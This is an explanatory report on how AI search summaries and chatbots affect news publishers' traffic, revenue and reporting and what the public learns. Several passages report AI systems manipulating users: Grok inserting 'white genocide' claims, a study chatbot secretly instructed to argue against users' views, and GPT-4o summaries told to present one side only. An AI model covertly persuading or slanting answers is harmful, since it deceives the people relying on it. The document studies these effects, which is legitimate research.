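The head of Google Search said in 2025 that the number of clicks to websites was stable and the quality of those clicks had risen. In its reply to Pew, the company repeated that AI features lead people to ask more questions.

To cancel an overall loss of 16%, people would have to search about 19% more. In the April draft, participants with summaries ran an average of 98 searches over the two weeks, and those without ran about 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true effect could be anything from 12 fewer searches per person to 22 more. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise large enough to cancel the loss, though the researchers describe it as no change.

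Counting clicks per person is a better test because it accounts for any extra searching. Over the two weeks, the control group made 16 clicks per person on searches where Google had produced a summary, and people without summaries made 7.6 more. The two groups made about the same number of clicks on everything else. If the summaries led people to search more, the extra searches did not make up for the lost visits.

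Google has a better argument over a longer period, because without AI Overviews some people might have moved to ChatGPT altogether, and websites would then have lost those searches too. Seufert recalls Google employees asking what else the company could have done when chatbots threatened its business. The experiment can't show how many people would have left, because it compared Google with and without summaries for two weeks, and hardly anyone noticed the difference.

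Sen acknowledged that Google may define click quality by something the experiment did not measure, such as whether visitors go on to buy something. Google has never published its measure. Agarwal and Sen's measures are probably closer to what matters to a news site, which usually earns money from time spent on the page and from new subscribers, though the experiment did not record subscriptions.

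Google told the Economist it had seen no "dramatic decline" in outbound clicks but would not share its data, according to 9to5Google. Agarwal assumes Google has already run the same experiment on millions of its users. If it has, publishing the results would help its case more than criticizing the outside studies.

### How far the result applies to news

The experiment covered only desktop computers, although many people search mainly on their phones. Radsch expects the losses to be larger on phones. That is plausible, since a summary fills more of a small screen and Google may hide the sources until the user taps "Show more". But neither the experiment nor the Pew panel gives a separate figure for phones.

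The participants were paid volunteers who qualified by browsing a lot, so they were not typical. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that they may know more about the web than most people. If they are also more comfortable with AI, the experiment overstates the average loss of clicks. But their average age was about 38, and the summaries reduced clicks more among older people, so the experiment could instead understate the loss. It lasted only two weeks, but the participants were not new to AI Overviews, which had been on Google's American results pages for more than a year and a half.

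The experiment also doesn't show how many visits websites would get if Google had never built AI Overviews. Before AI Overviews, Google often answered questions with an extract from a website at the top of the results, and Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research in which such features also reduced clicks. If Google withdrew AI Overviews and brought back more of these extracts, websites would recover fewer visits than the experiment suggests.

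Agarwal and Sen counted visits to every kind of site, from shops to encyclopaedias, and give no separate result for news, which is the study's most important limit for journalism. Google produced summaries on 41% of their participants' searches but on only 7.5% of the trending political searches in Xu and colleagues' audit. It also tends to show press reports instead of a summary when people search for the latest events. On breaking stories, newspapers therefore probably lose a smaller share of their search visits than the 16% average. They probably lose a larger share on explanatory articles, such as one on how the war in Iran began, because Google most often writes summaries for the kind of question those articles answer.

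## What happened to publishers and their reporting

Lost clicks affect public knowledge only if publishers lose visits overall, the lost visits cost them money, they cut original reporting as a result, and people end up knowing less. Any of these steps could fail. A publisher might find readers elsewhere, rely on subscriptions, or cut other content, such as horoscopes, before original reporting. There is plenty of evidence on the first step, some on the second and very little on the third. On the fourth, there is good research on places that lost a newspaper, but it mostly concerns closures from before answer engines existed.

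### Visits from search

Most of the figures on visits come from Chartbeat, which sells publishers software for tracking their readers. According to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, Google Search sent 33% fewer visits to about 2,500 news sites in the year to November 2025. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones, fell by 21%.

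The fall in Google referrals has since become steeper. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) puts the yearly drop at 40%. According to *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), that figure covers hundreds of publishers from July 2025 to July 2026 and is twice the previous year's drop. The most recent figures, in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026), give the share of publishers' page views that came from search engines in the third quarter of each year.

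| Region | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 21% | 12% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% |

Search's share of traffic can fall without a drop in visits from search if other traffic grows, as Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. But Chartbeat says that total traffic in its network held steady. If that was also true in North America, page views from search fell there by about 43%, close to the 40% drop in Google referrals.

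Total traffic has fallen much less than search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that average weekly page views fell 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025, which Chartbeat considers normal after a year with so many elections. The share of page views that came from other pages on the same site rose from 38% in 2024 to about 41% by the end of 2025, and the share from emails, apps and private messages grew from 7% to 10%. Chatbots have replaced very little of the lost search traffic. ChatGPT sent publishers more than three times as many page views as a year earlier, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1%.

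Steady page views may hide a loss of readers, though. If casual visitors from Google disappear while loyal readers each open more articles, the total barely changes, but fewer people see the reporting. Estimates from the analytics company Similarweb look worse than Chartbeat's data. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) uses them to show that visits to the top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The starting month exaggerates the fall, because the presidential election increased news traffic that November.

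Small sites lost the most search traffic, with declines of 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at sites with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% at larger ones. Chartbeat labels these as changes over one year, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, which had the figures exclusively, says they cover two. Larger sites lost less, probably because readers of well-known outlets more often go straight to them.

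Publishers expected search referrals to fall more slowly than they have. The 280 media leaders surveyed for the Reuters Institute's 2026 trends report forecast a 43% fall over three years. Chartbeat recorded nearly as large a fall in one year, though that year began before the survey. A widely quoted British forecast that Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 has a much weaker basis. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports that the publishers' trade body AOP took a 7.1% fall at eight publishing groups between the first and second quarters of 2025 and assumed that it would repeat every quarter. Some of that fall may have been seasonal. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026), which draws on a poll of newspaper executives, suggests that many of them have already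 been through the worst of the decline and may be too pessimistic about the rest.

### How much of the fall AI Overviews explain

The experiment that removed AI Overviews allows a rough estimate of how much traffic a news site loses to them. Suppose a site gets 100 visits, 40 of them from search, and Google puts a summary on 42% of searches, about the rate in the experiment. If all searches send the site visitors at the same rate, 16.8 of its 40 search visits come from searches with a summary. In the experiment, the summaries reduced clicks on such searches by 39.8%, so the site loses 6.7 visits. Its search traffic falls by about 17% and its total traffic by about 7%.

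The assumption about equal rates is reasonable for websites in general, since the experiment found similar click rates on both kinds of search once the summaries were gone. In Chartbeat's data, search brought about 35% of arrivals in North America in 2025, which is fairly close to the 40%. Chartbeat's own figure of 21% is lower because it also counts pages that readers reach from another page on the same site, roughly four in ten of the total. The New York Times got 36.5% of its traffic from unpaid search results in April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The Chartbeat calculation gives only 20% for North America by the third quarter of 2026.

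The estimated 17% fall in search traffic is about half of the 33% that Chartbeat measured, and the true gap is probably wider. Google was already showing some summaries in November 2024, so only the increase since then could have contributed to the fall. Google also shows summaries less often for news searches. If they appeared on 10% of the searches that lead to news sites, search visits would fall by 4%.

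The choice of starting month accounts for some of the difference. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reports that Google referrals had fallen by only 21% since May 2023, a year before AI Overviews existed. If both figures end in the same month, referrals must have risen by nearly a fifth between May 2023 and November 2024, the month of the American election. The 21% fall is not far from 17%, but that may be a coincidence, because Chartbeat also found a 34% drop between December 2024 and December 2025, when the election no longer inflated the starting figure.

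The starting month can't explain the 40% fall between July 2025 and July 2026. AI Overviews alone could have caused it only if Google had gone from showing them on no searches to showing them on every search.

Other candidates include AI Mode, which Google introduced in 2025, and chatbots. In both experiments, people who had to use AI Mode clicked on far fewer websites. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of chatbots by Nicolas Padilla and three colleagues, who followed 2,041 Americans as they took up ChatGPT and similar tools in 2022 and 2023. Their searching did not change for about 20 weeks, then fell 21.7% below its earlier average, mostly on searches worded as questions. If a third of the public did the same, total searches would fall by about 7%.

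Google also changes its rankings several times a year, and a December 2025 update made many major publishers less visible in search. People also seem to click less even when they see no summary. Seer Interactive found that the click rate on searches without an AI Overview fell by 41% in a year, for reasons that remain unclear. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025), Similarweb found that the share of Google news searches ending without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched. The share that led to a website therefore fell by about 30%, even though Google shows relatively few summaries for news.

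Some of the decline has nothing to do with search. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that AI is not the root cause, because the number of people going straight to news sites or searching for them by name was already falling. Data on 30 large news sites in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) partly support this. Before May 2024, direct visits were falling while visits from search were stable. Both fell after Google launched AI Overviews that month and changed its rankings in August.

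The strongest sign that AI summaries caused some of the traffic loss is that explainers and similar pages lost search visitors while breaking news did not. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports figures from Define Media Group, which manages search traffic for large American publishers. Search clicks to 64 publishers have fallen by 42% since AI Overviews launched. At 15 of Define's top news brands, search visits to explainers, how-to articles and product reviews fell by 40% after November 2024, while web search visits to breaking news rose by 2%. Google mostly withholds summaries from breaking news and writes them for the kind of question an explainer answers, so if summaries were taking clicks, explainers would be expected to lose more visits than breaking news. However, a ranking change that favoured fresh news could produce a similar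 pattern.

Breaking news at those 15 brands gained far more from Discover, which sent 168% more visits than in November 2024. Those publishers are no less dependent on Google, since they now rely more on Discover, whose rules Google can also change, as it did in February 2026, when Discover traffic dipped again.

AI Overviews probably account for less than half of the fall in search visits. AI answers of all kinds probably account for a larger share than Overviews alone, but nobody has measured it.

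### Income and jobs

The cost of a lost visit depends on how a publisher makes money. A site that sells advertising loses income immediately, while one that sells subscriptions loses a potential subscriber. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, 2020) found that Spanish news sites lost both visits and advertising revenue after Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014. There seems to be no comparable study of answer engines, so the evidence comes mainly from what companies tell their staff and investors.

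Business Insider told employees on 2 December 2026 that it would cut about a quarter of its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). Its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social platforms were sending "less reliable traffic" and that AI was answering more questions directly. The company had already cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, when Baesler's predecessor warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic.

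AI answers can't be the only cause. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google didn't launch AI Overviews until the last of those three years. In the memo, Baesler also blames social media, which had already sharply reduced the visits it sent to publishers across the industry.

Vox Media, the American company that launched The Verge, began selling parts of its business in May 2026. UCLA Anderson Review attributes the sales to the "decimation of search traffic". But Vox also relied on social media, and losing traffic from either source could have forced it to sell, and nothing published separates the two effects.

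On 22 July 2026 Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, told investors that its Google referrals had fallen 55% over a year. It halved its interim dividend and said it no longer expected a recovery. PPC Land's *Publishers threaten to cut Google off as ad supply falls* (2026) contrasts this with Alphabet's results of the same day, which showed Google's search advertising up 17% to $63.3 billion. The contrast doesn't show that Google took Reach's money. In the experiment, the summaries had no measurable effect on ad clicks, and most search ads appear when people want to buy something. A better sign that money is leaving publishers' pages is that Google's revenue from placing ads on other companies' sites fell over the year to the third quarter of 2025, while its search advertising grew.

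American companies reported similar losses in November. Ziff Davis, which publishes technology and games sites such as IGN, lost 37% of its Google referrals (Rijo, 2026, *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*). AI Overviews displayed its pages 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks it received. USA TODAY Co. cut costs by $100 million.

The companies reported traffic falls similar to those Chartbeat measured independently, although their executives have reasons to blame Google. Doing so is easier than blaming their own decisions, and several publishers want compensation. Newsroom automation is a less likely explanation for job losses, since 67% of media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey said that AI efficiencies had not led to any job cuts so far.

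### What publishers changed

A company can lay off salespeople or video producers and keep its investigative team, so job cuts don't show how much reporting has been lost. Nobody seems to have counted original reports before and after answer engines arrived. The closest study, by Zhao and Berman, examines how large news sites changed their pages, hiring and rules for AI crawlers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

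Zhao and Berman found no sign that the 30 sites in their sample shrank their newsrooms in particular. Job advertisements for writers, editors and similar roles declined more slowly than those for other jobs, so their share rose. This is weak evidence, because advertisements measure openings rather than employment, and the category includes technical writers. The sample also defines news loosely, since it includes ESPN, the celebrity site TMZ and IGN. The most important limitation is that the study focuses on the period before May 2024, when visits from search were still stable. Business Insider, which is in the sample, cut 21% of its staff a year after that.

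Publishers added interactive features and advertising rather than large amounts of cheap text. Zhao and Berman compared the structure of news pages with the 100 largest retail sites, to account for general changes in web design. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms grew 68% faster on news sites, and advertising and tracking components grew 50% faster. The page elements that mark articles and sections fell by 31% relative to the retailers, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Zhao and Berman take this to mean that publishers are moving to formats that chatbots can't easily copy. The extra advertising also suggests that publishers are trying to earn more from each remaining visit, which may make the pages less pleasant to read.

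About three-quarters of the sites also told OpenAI's crawlers to stay away, and seem to have lost readers as a result. Zhao and Berman compared weekly visits to sites that had just blocked AI crawlers with visits to sites that had not yet done so or never did. In the six weeks after blocking, visits fell by about 7% relative to the other sites. Three separate sources of traffic data gave nearly the same figure. One source records the browsing of a panel of American households, so the missing crawler visits can't be the whole explanation, but its margin of error includes zero. In a longer analysis, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about 20 weeks. Sites ranked below the top 100 showed no loss.

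Zhao and Berman suspect that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought to visit them. The timing makes this doubtful. Most sites blocked the crawlers in 2023, and OpenAI's main crawler collects pages for training, so blocking it should change a chatbot's answers only after the company trains a new model, which takes much longer than six weeks. Something else may have changed at those sites at the same time. Zhao and Berman found no other changes to the instructions for crawlers at 19 of the 24 sites that blocked, but those instructions would not show a change in marketing or subject matter. The result is a poor guide to the effects of blocking today, because assistants now fetch pages as they answer and a blocked site can disappear from an answer immediately.

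Answer engines may also make original reporting more attractive to publishers. If a summary can replace an explainer but not a scoop, publishers should spend less on explainers and more on scoops. Media leaders told the Reuters Institute that they would focus on original reporting, and many of the publishers in Tobitt's report have moved away from material produced mainly to attract search traffic.

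This argument has two weaknesses. Explainers and product reviews were cheap to produce and drew visitors for years, so they probably helped pay for reporting that drew fewer. Publishers may also reserve new reporting for people who pay. Business Insider is building a premium subscription, due in early 2027, that will offer scoops and analysis on technology, media and finance. Most people would learn of those scoops only through other outlets or answer engines that repeat them.

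### Copying before answer engines

Original reporting was already poorly rewarded before answer engines arrived. Reporting a story can take weeks, but a rival can rewrite it in minutes, because copyright protects an article's wording and not its facts. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud measured this copying in *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2020), using everything that French news media published online in 2013. Their software grouped the articles by event, identified which outlet published first and compared the texts. A quarter of the stories reappeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes, and only 33% of the content was original.

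They also found that readers partly made up for the copying by shifting towards the outlets that produced original stories, so a newspaper that regularly broke news gained a larger audience even though its rivals copied each story. This preserved some of the incentive to report.

That reward depends on readers noticing where a story came from. Answer engines make this harder when they cite a copy instead of the original, as Perplexity Pro did with the Texas Tribune, or answer questions about BBC stories without citing the BBC. Even a correct citation gives the publisher little if nobody opens it. Abu-Fadel reports that Ezra Eeman of WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers, sees more value in citations. Eeman thinks they can build recognition and help publishers in commercial negotiations, because a publisher that appears in most answers can argue that AI firms need it.

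### Why Google News worked differently

Research on Google News, an earlier intermediary that lists headlines with short extracts, mostly found that it increased visits to publishers' sites, although publishers in the 2000s and 2010s accused it of taking their readers. The best test came in Spain, where Google closed the service after a new law required aggregators to pay for extracts. Calzada and Gil estimated that daily visits to Spanish news sites then fell by 8% to 14%, with the largest losses at outlets that had fewer visitors.

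*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), by Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, compares people who had used Google News before it closed in Spain with similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers lost visits, but large ones saw no significant change. The former users replaced some of what they had read on Google News, but they read less breaking news and less about subjects that their favourite outlets covered poorly. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker (2017) found something similar in the United States. After a contract dispute removed Associated Press articles from Google News, its users were less likely to read about a story in depth on other sites.

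News aggregators add visits to publishers by showing readers stories they would not have found, but they also take visits away because some readers read the extract and don't click through. Google News added more visits than it took away, so visits to publishers fell when it closed. An AI answer gives readers much more of the story than a headline and two lines, so it should take away more visits. In experiments, clicks to websites did rise when researchers removed AI Overviews.

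The two results come from different kinds of test, though, because Spain lost a whole service, while the experiment removed one feature from Google Search. If Google Search itself closed, publishers would lose far more visits than they now lose to summaries. Publishers seem to still gain from search as a whole but lose from the summaries that Google has added to it. The comparison is less clear for chatbots, because nobody knows how many people who ask ChatGPT about a story would otherwise have looked for a news report.

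### When a newspaper closes

Research on American newspapers that closed or opened supports the last step, from less reporting to a less informed public. But newspapers tend to close in places already in decline, so a fall in voting after a closure might have happened anyway. *Do Newspapers Matter?* (2013), by Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Miguel Garrido, examined a case where this was unlikely. The Cincinnati Post closed on the last day of 2007, when an agreement with its rival, the Enquirer, expired. The agreement had set that date 30 years earlier, so local events at the time did not determine when the paper closed.

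After the Post closed, fewer candidates ran for municipal office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied on it most, incumbents were more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. This happened even though the Enquirer increased its coverage of those suburbs, at least for a time. Turnout was still lower in 2010, but the other effects faded. The study covers one closure and few elections, so its estimates are imprecise.

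Larger studies support this. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) that local governments paid 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more interest on their borrowing after a newspaper closed, and that local economic decline did not explain the increase. Lenders apparently considered a government riskier when no reporter was watching it. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) found that companies' local facilities broke the law slightly more often after a closure and paid about 15% more in penalties. Everyone in the area bears these costs, including people who never read the newspaper.

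These studies measure voting, interest rates and fines, which should change if fewer people are watching, but they don't measure what people know. They also concern newspapers that closed, mostly because they had lost print advertising. A publisher that loses a third of its search visits may shrink without closing, and nobody has shown that the harm is proportional to the amount of reporting lost.

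Where reporting disappears probably matters more than how much disappears. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), by Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson, studied American daily newspapers from 1869 onwards. It found that an additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and that most of this effect came from the first newspaper in a market. By that reasoning, the cuts at Business Insider should do limited harm to public knowledge, because many other outlets cover finance and technology. But a local site with 5,000 page views a day may employ the only reporter who attends council meetings, and sites of that size lost the most search traffic. Chartbeat doesn't separate local news from its other small clients, so it is unknown how many of them employ the only reporter covering a council.

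## What people learn from AI answers, and what a society shares

The public can end up knowing more or less even if the amount of reporting stays the same, because people may learn differently from a written answer than from a page of links. Experiments on individuals have given conflicting results, mostly because researchers measured different kinds of learning.

### Facts and depth

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People researched a topic using either AI summaries or ordinary web links, then wrote advice about it. Those who used the summaries reported shallower knowledge, wrote less informative advice and were less likely to follow it themselves, even when the summaries and links contained the same core facts.

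People's reports of their own knowledge are weak evidence, but one of the experiments did not rely on them. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know how the advice writers had done their research, found the advice written after AI use less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy.

Melumad and Yun attribute this to the fact that people who open several links have to work out for themselves what matters and how it fits together, while people who read a summary do not. Adding links to the AI answers did not help. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, but only about one in four opened any of them, and their knowledge was just as shallow. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries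 leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid the same however good their advice was. People who need the advice for themselves might research more thoroughly, although the results held for topics that mattered to participants personally.

Experiments on political knowledge found no such loss. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in Britain with 2,858 people. Each person researched two of four political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers measured their beliefs before and after. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the result held for all four issues, even when the researchers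 had told the chatbot to be more persuasive. Most of the team worked at the institute, part of the British government, and one worked at Anthropic, which sells a chatbot.

Taylor and Richey got a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*, using two experiments with nationally representative samples, one on American crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. They also understood what they read better than the Google users did.

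These results can all be true. Someone can learn from one paragraph that crime has fallen, and so agree with a true statement about it, but still be unable to explain why it fell or advise anyone on what to do. The political experiments are closer to news in subject. Melumad and Yun's tasks mostly required practical advice, which readers seldom need to give after reading the news. But a voter weighing two policies needs more than a correct figure.

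The experiments also told everyone to do some research, which exaggerates how much people read at home. In Pew's data, people clicked an ordinary result in only 15% of visits to search pages that had no AI summary. Without an AI answer, many people would therefore have read a line or two of text and moved on. For them, the fairer comparison may be Taylor and Richey's group that had no help, and they probably gain from an AI answer. None of these experiments tested whether people knew the week's news, and no published experiment from 2026 seems to have done so.

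### Answers that take a side

AI answers can also change people's opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

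Compared with seeing no summary, the summaries of benefits made people's attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. The two groups therefore differed by almost 0.8 points, although they saw the same 12 results. The summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and policy views by about a third of a point, while the summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy views. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade.

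Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so their effect came from what they left out. An audit that checks each claim against its source would have found little wrong with them. The experiment can't show how often Google's summaries have this effect, because real AI Overviews do not normally have instructions to mention only one side. The participants also couldn't open the links, and they answered the questions right after viewing the page, so the shift may not last.

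A company could make its chatbot one-sided on purpose. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of a subtler attempt. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for four weeks without manipulation and then for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

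Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views differ), which was barely distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the equivalent shifts were 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people who used the biased chatbot, although the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the site to encourage it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them.

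Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because in ordinary life people seldom start the conversations in which persuasion works. This conclusion applies less to answer engines, because someone who searches for arguments about basic income has already raised the subject and gets an answer when they want one. One of the team's side experiments is closer to this situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a positive or a balanced view. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 standard deviations, and still by 0.10 three weeks later.

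Methods that make chatbots more persuasive may also make them less accurate. The Stanford team's *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) cites experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found this effect.

### One mistake shared by many

An error matters more to a society when everyone makes it at once. Suppose five news outlets report on whether a bridge was bombed, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. A reader who follows all five and believes the majority will be wrong only if at least three outlets are, which happens about 0.9% of the time. A reader who relies on one answer engine with the same error rate will be wrong 10% of the time.

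Few people follow five outlets, but independence among outlets helps a society even if each person reads only one. If readers divide evenly among the five, an average of 10% of them believe something false about each story, the same as with one engine. But most readers are wrong on only 0.9% of stories, whereas with a single engine all of them are wrong on 10%. With five outlets, somebody has almost always read the correct version and can tell the others.

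The example overstates how reliable the outlets are together, because outlets copy one another. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud found that only a third of what French news media published online was original. If all five outlets repeated the same report on two out of three stories and reported independently on the rest, the majority would be wrong about 7% of the time.

The example also understates how accurate an engine can be, because an engine can read several outlets. Suppose it follows the majority of five independent reports and then makes its own mistake in 4% of answers, which is about the rate at which claims in AI Overviews conflicted with a cited page. It would be wrong about 4.8% of the time, about half as often as any one outlet. But if all five reports were copies of one original, the engine would add its own errors to the original's 10% error rate and be wrong about 13% of the time.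 Answers with five citations can therefore have very different error rates.

An engine doesn't necessarily make the same mistake for all its users. Mistakes in writing can differ between replies, since the model writes each one anew. Mistakes in retrieval are more likely to be the same, because many users' questions lead to the same wrong page. In the Stanford test, even assistants from different companies tended to make similar wrong substitutions. Checking one assistant against another therefore protects a person better against invented details than against a missing report.

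In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of how people come to share an error over time. Each person starts with one independent but unreliable clue about a fact, then repeatedly adjusts their belief towards those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on people's current beliefs and gives them a summary, which also influences them. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, and the researchers measure how far it is from the average of all the original clues, the best estimate the group could have made.

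An AI system that retrains quickly keeps learning from beliefs it has already influenced, which gives more influence to any group whose views already count for too much. No way of weighting the training data then reliably improves on having no AI, though some ways do when retraining is slow. Systems that each serve one community or topic, as a local newspaper does, improve learning in every setting the researchers considered. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

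The model fits breaking news poorly. Nobody in it learns a new fact after the start, while reporters establish new facts every day. The AI in the model also learns from its users' beliefs, which an engine that fetches this morning's articles doesn't do. The same loop could still develop in news if outlets wrote articles from AI answers and answer engines then cited those articles.

### Assistants that rely on different sources

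The opposite worry is that assistants will divide the public because they rely on different outlets. In the Stanford test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in more than a quarter of its answers, while Claude never did. Users of different assistants might have fewer facts in common than people who read the same newspaper.

So far, answer engines that use different sources have given people similar facts. Grok 4 and Claude both answered at least 90% of the Stanford multiple-choice questions correctly, presumably because most outlets report the same date or death toll. Answers are more likely to differ in how they explain an event. A company could also easily build and sell an assistant that is slanted on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes left-leaning and right-leaning fact-checking chatbots, each made by limiting its searches to outlets on one side and telling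 it to express that side's principles.

There is some evidence that assistants don't limit how much of the web their users explore. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that people who use language models explore more of the web individually. This is only an association, and it may arise because curious people are quicker to take up new tools.

Assistants that use separate sources protect a society from shared mistakes, as independent outlets do, but leave people with less in common than assistants that use the same sources. The worst combination would be assistants that choose commentary to suit their users' politics but take the underlying facts from the same few reports. Their users would disagree about what events meant and still share any errors about what happened.

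### The knowledge-collapse model

These examples assume that the amount of available knowledge is fixed. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask whether giving individuals better answers could reduce it. Their result depends on several conditions, although social media posts soon reported the paper as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

The model assumes that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms, and has no value without general knowledge. People acquire both through the same effort. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare fault fixes their own system and, by writing up the solution, adds a little to what all programmers know. But each person's contribution to general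 knowledge is too small to benefit them noticeably, so people choose how much effort to make based only on what they gain in their own case. In the basic model, AI provides specific advice and adds nothing to general knowledge.

More accurate AI advice gives people less reason to work things out for themselves, so they add less to the general stock of knowledge. That stock shrinks unless people replenish it, because knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. General knowledge also makes working things out worthwhile, so people do even less of it as the stock shrinks.

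In the model, the stock X is the inverse of the uncertainty that remains about general matters. If people's learning adds C in one period and changes in the world add uncertainty S, the next period's stock X′ is given by 1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + S. For illustration, if C is 1 and S is 0.1, the stock settles at 2.7. If people make half the effort, so C is 0.5, it settles at 2.0, about a quarter lower. This calculation leaves out the further fall in effort that a smaller stock causes.

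Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, which means that when the reward for effort falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third. If they respond less strongly, general knowledge declines as AI improves but settles above zero. If they respond more strongly, there is a tipping point, and a society whose general knowledge falls below it gradually loses all of it. Once AI advice is accurate enough, this happens no matter how much general knowledge the society starts with.

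Under either condition, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that people's welfare at first rises as AI advice becomes more accurate and later falls, so the best level of accuracy is below the maximum. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let the stock of general knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Better pooling of general knowledge, by contrast, always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, but with diminishing returns. When the pool is already large, multiplying its size by a given factor raises the AI accuracy that society can withstand by only a fixed amount.

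In the model, pooling general knowledge helps, while personal advice does harm. An explanation of how the war in Iran began is general knowledge, since it is the same for everyone who asks, so an engine that spreads such explanations more widely looks more like pooling than personal advice. Taken literally, the model counts in favour of AI news summaries.

The model assumes that people produce general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems, but most news comes from reporters paid by publishers. A version for news would replace personal effort with paid reporting. An answer engine would spread each report further but reduce the income from producing the next one. The outcome would again depend on an elasticity, here how much reporting publishers cut when their income from it falls by 10%. That elasticity is probably low for a broadcaster funded by a licence fee and high for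 a site that depends on search traffic, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Objections to the model

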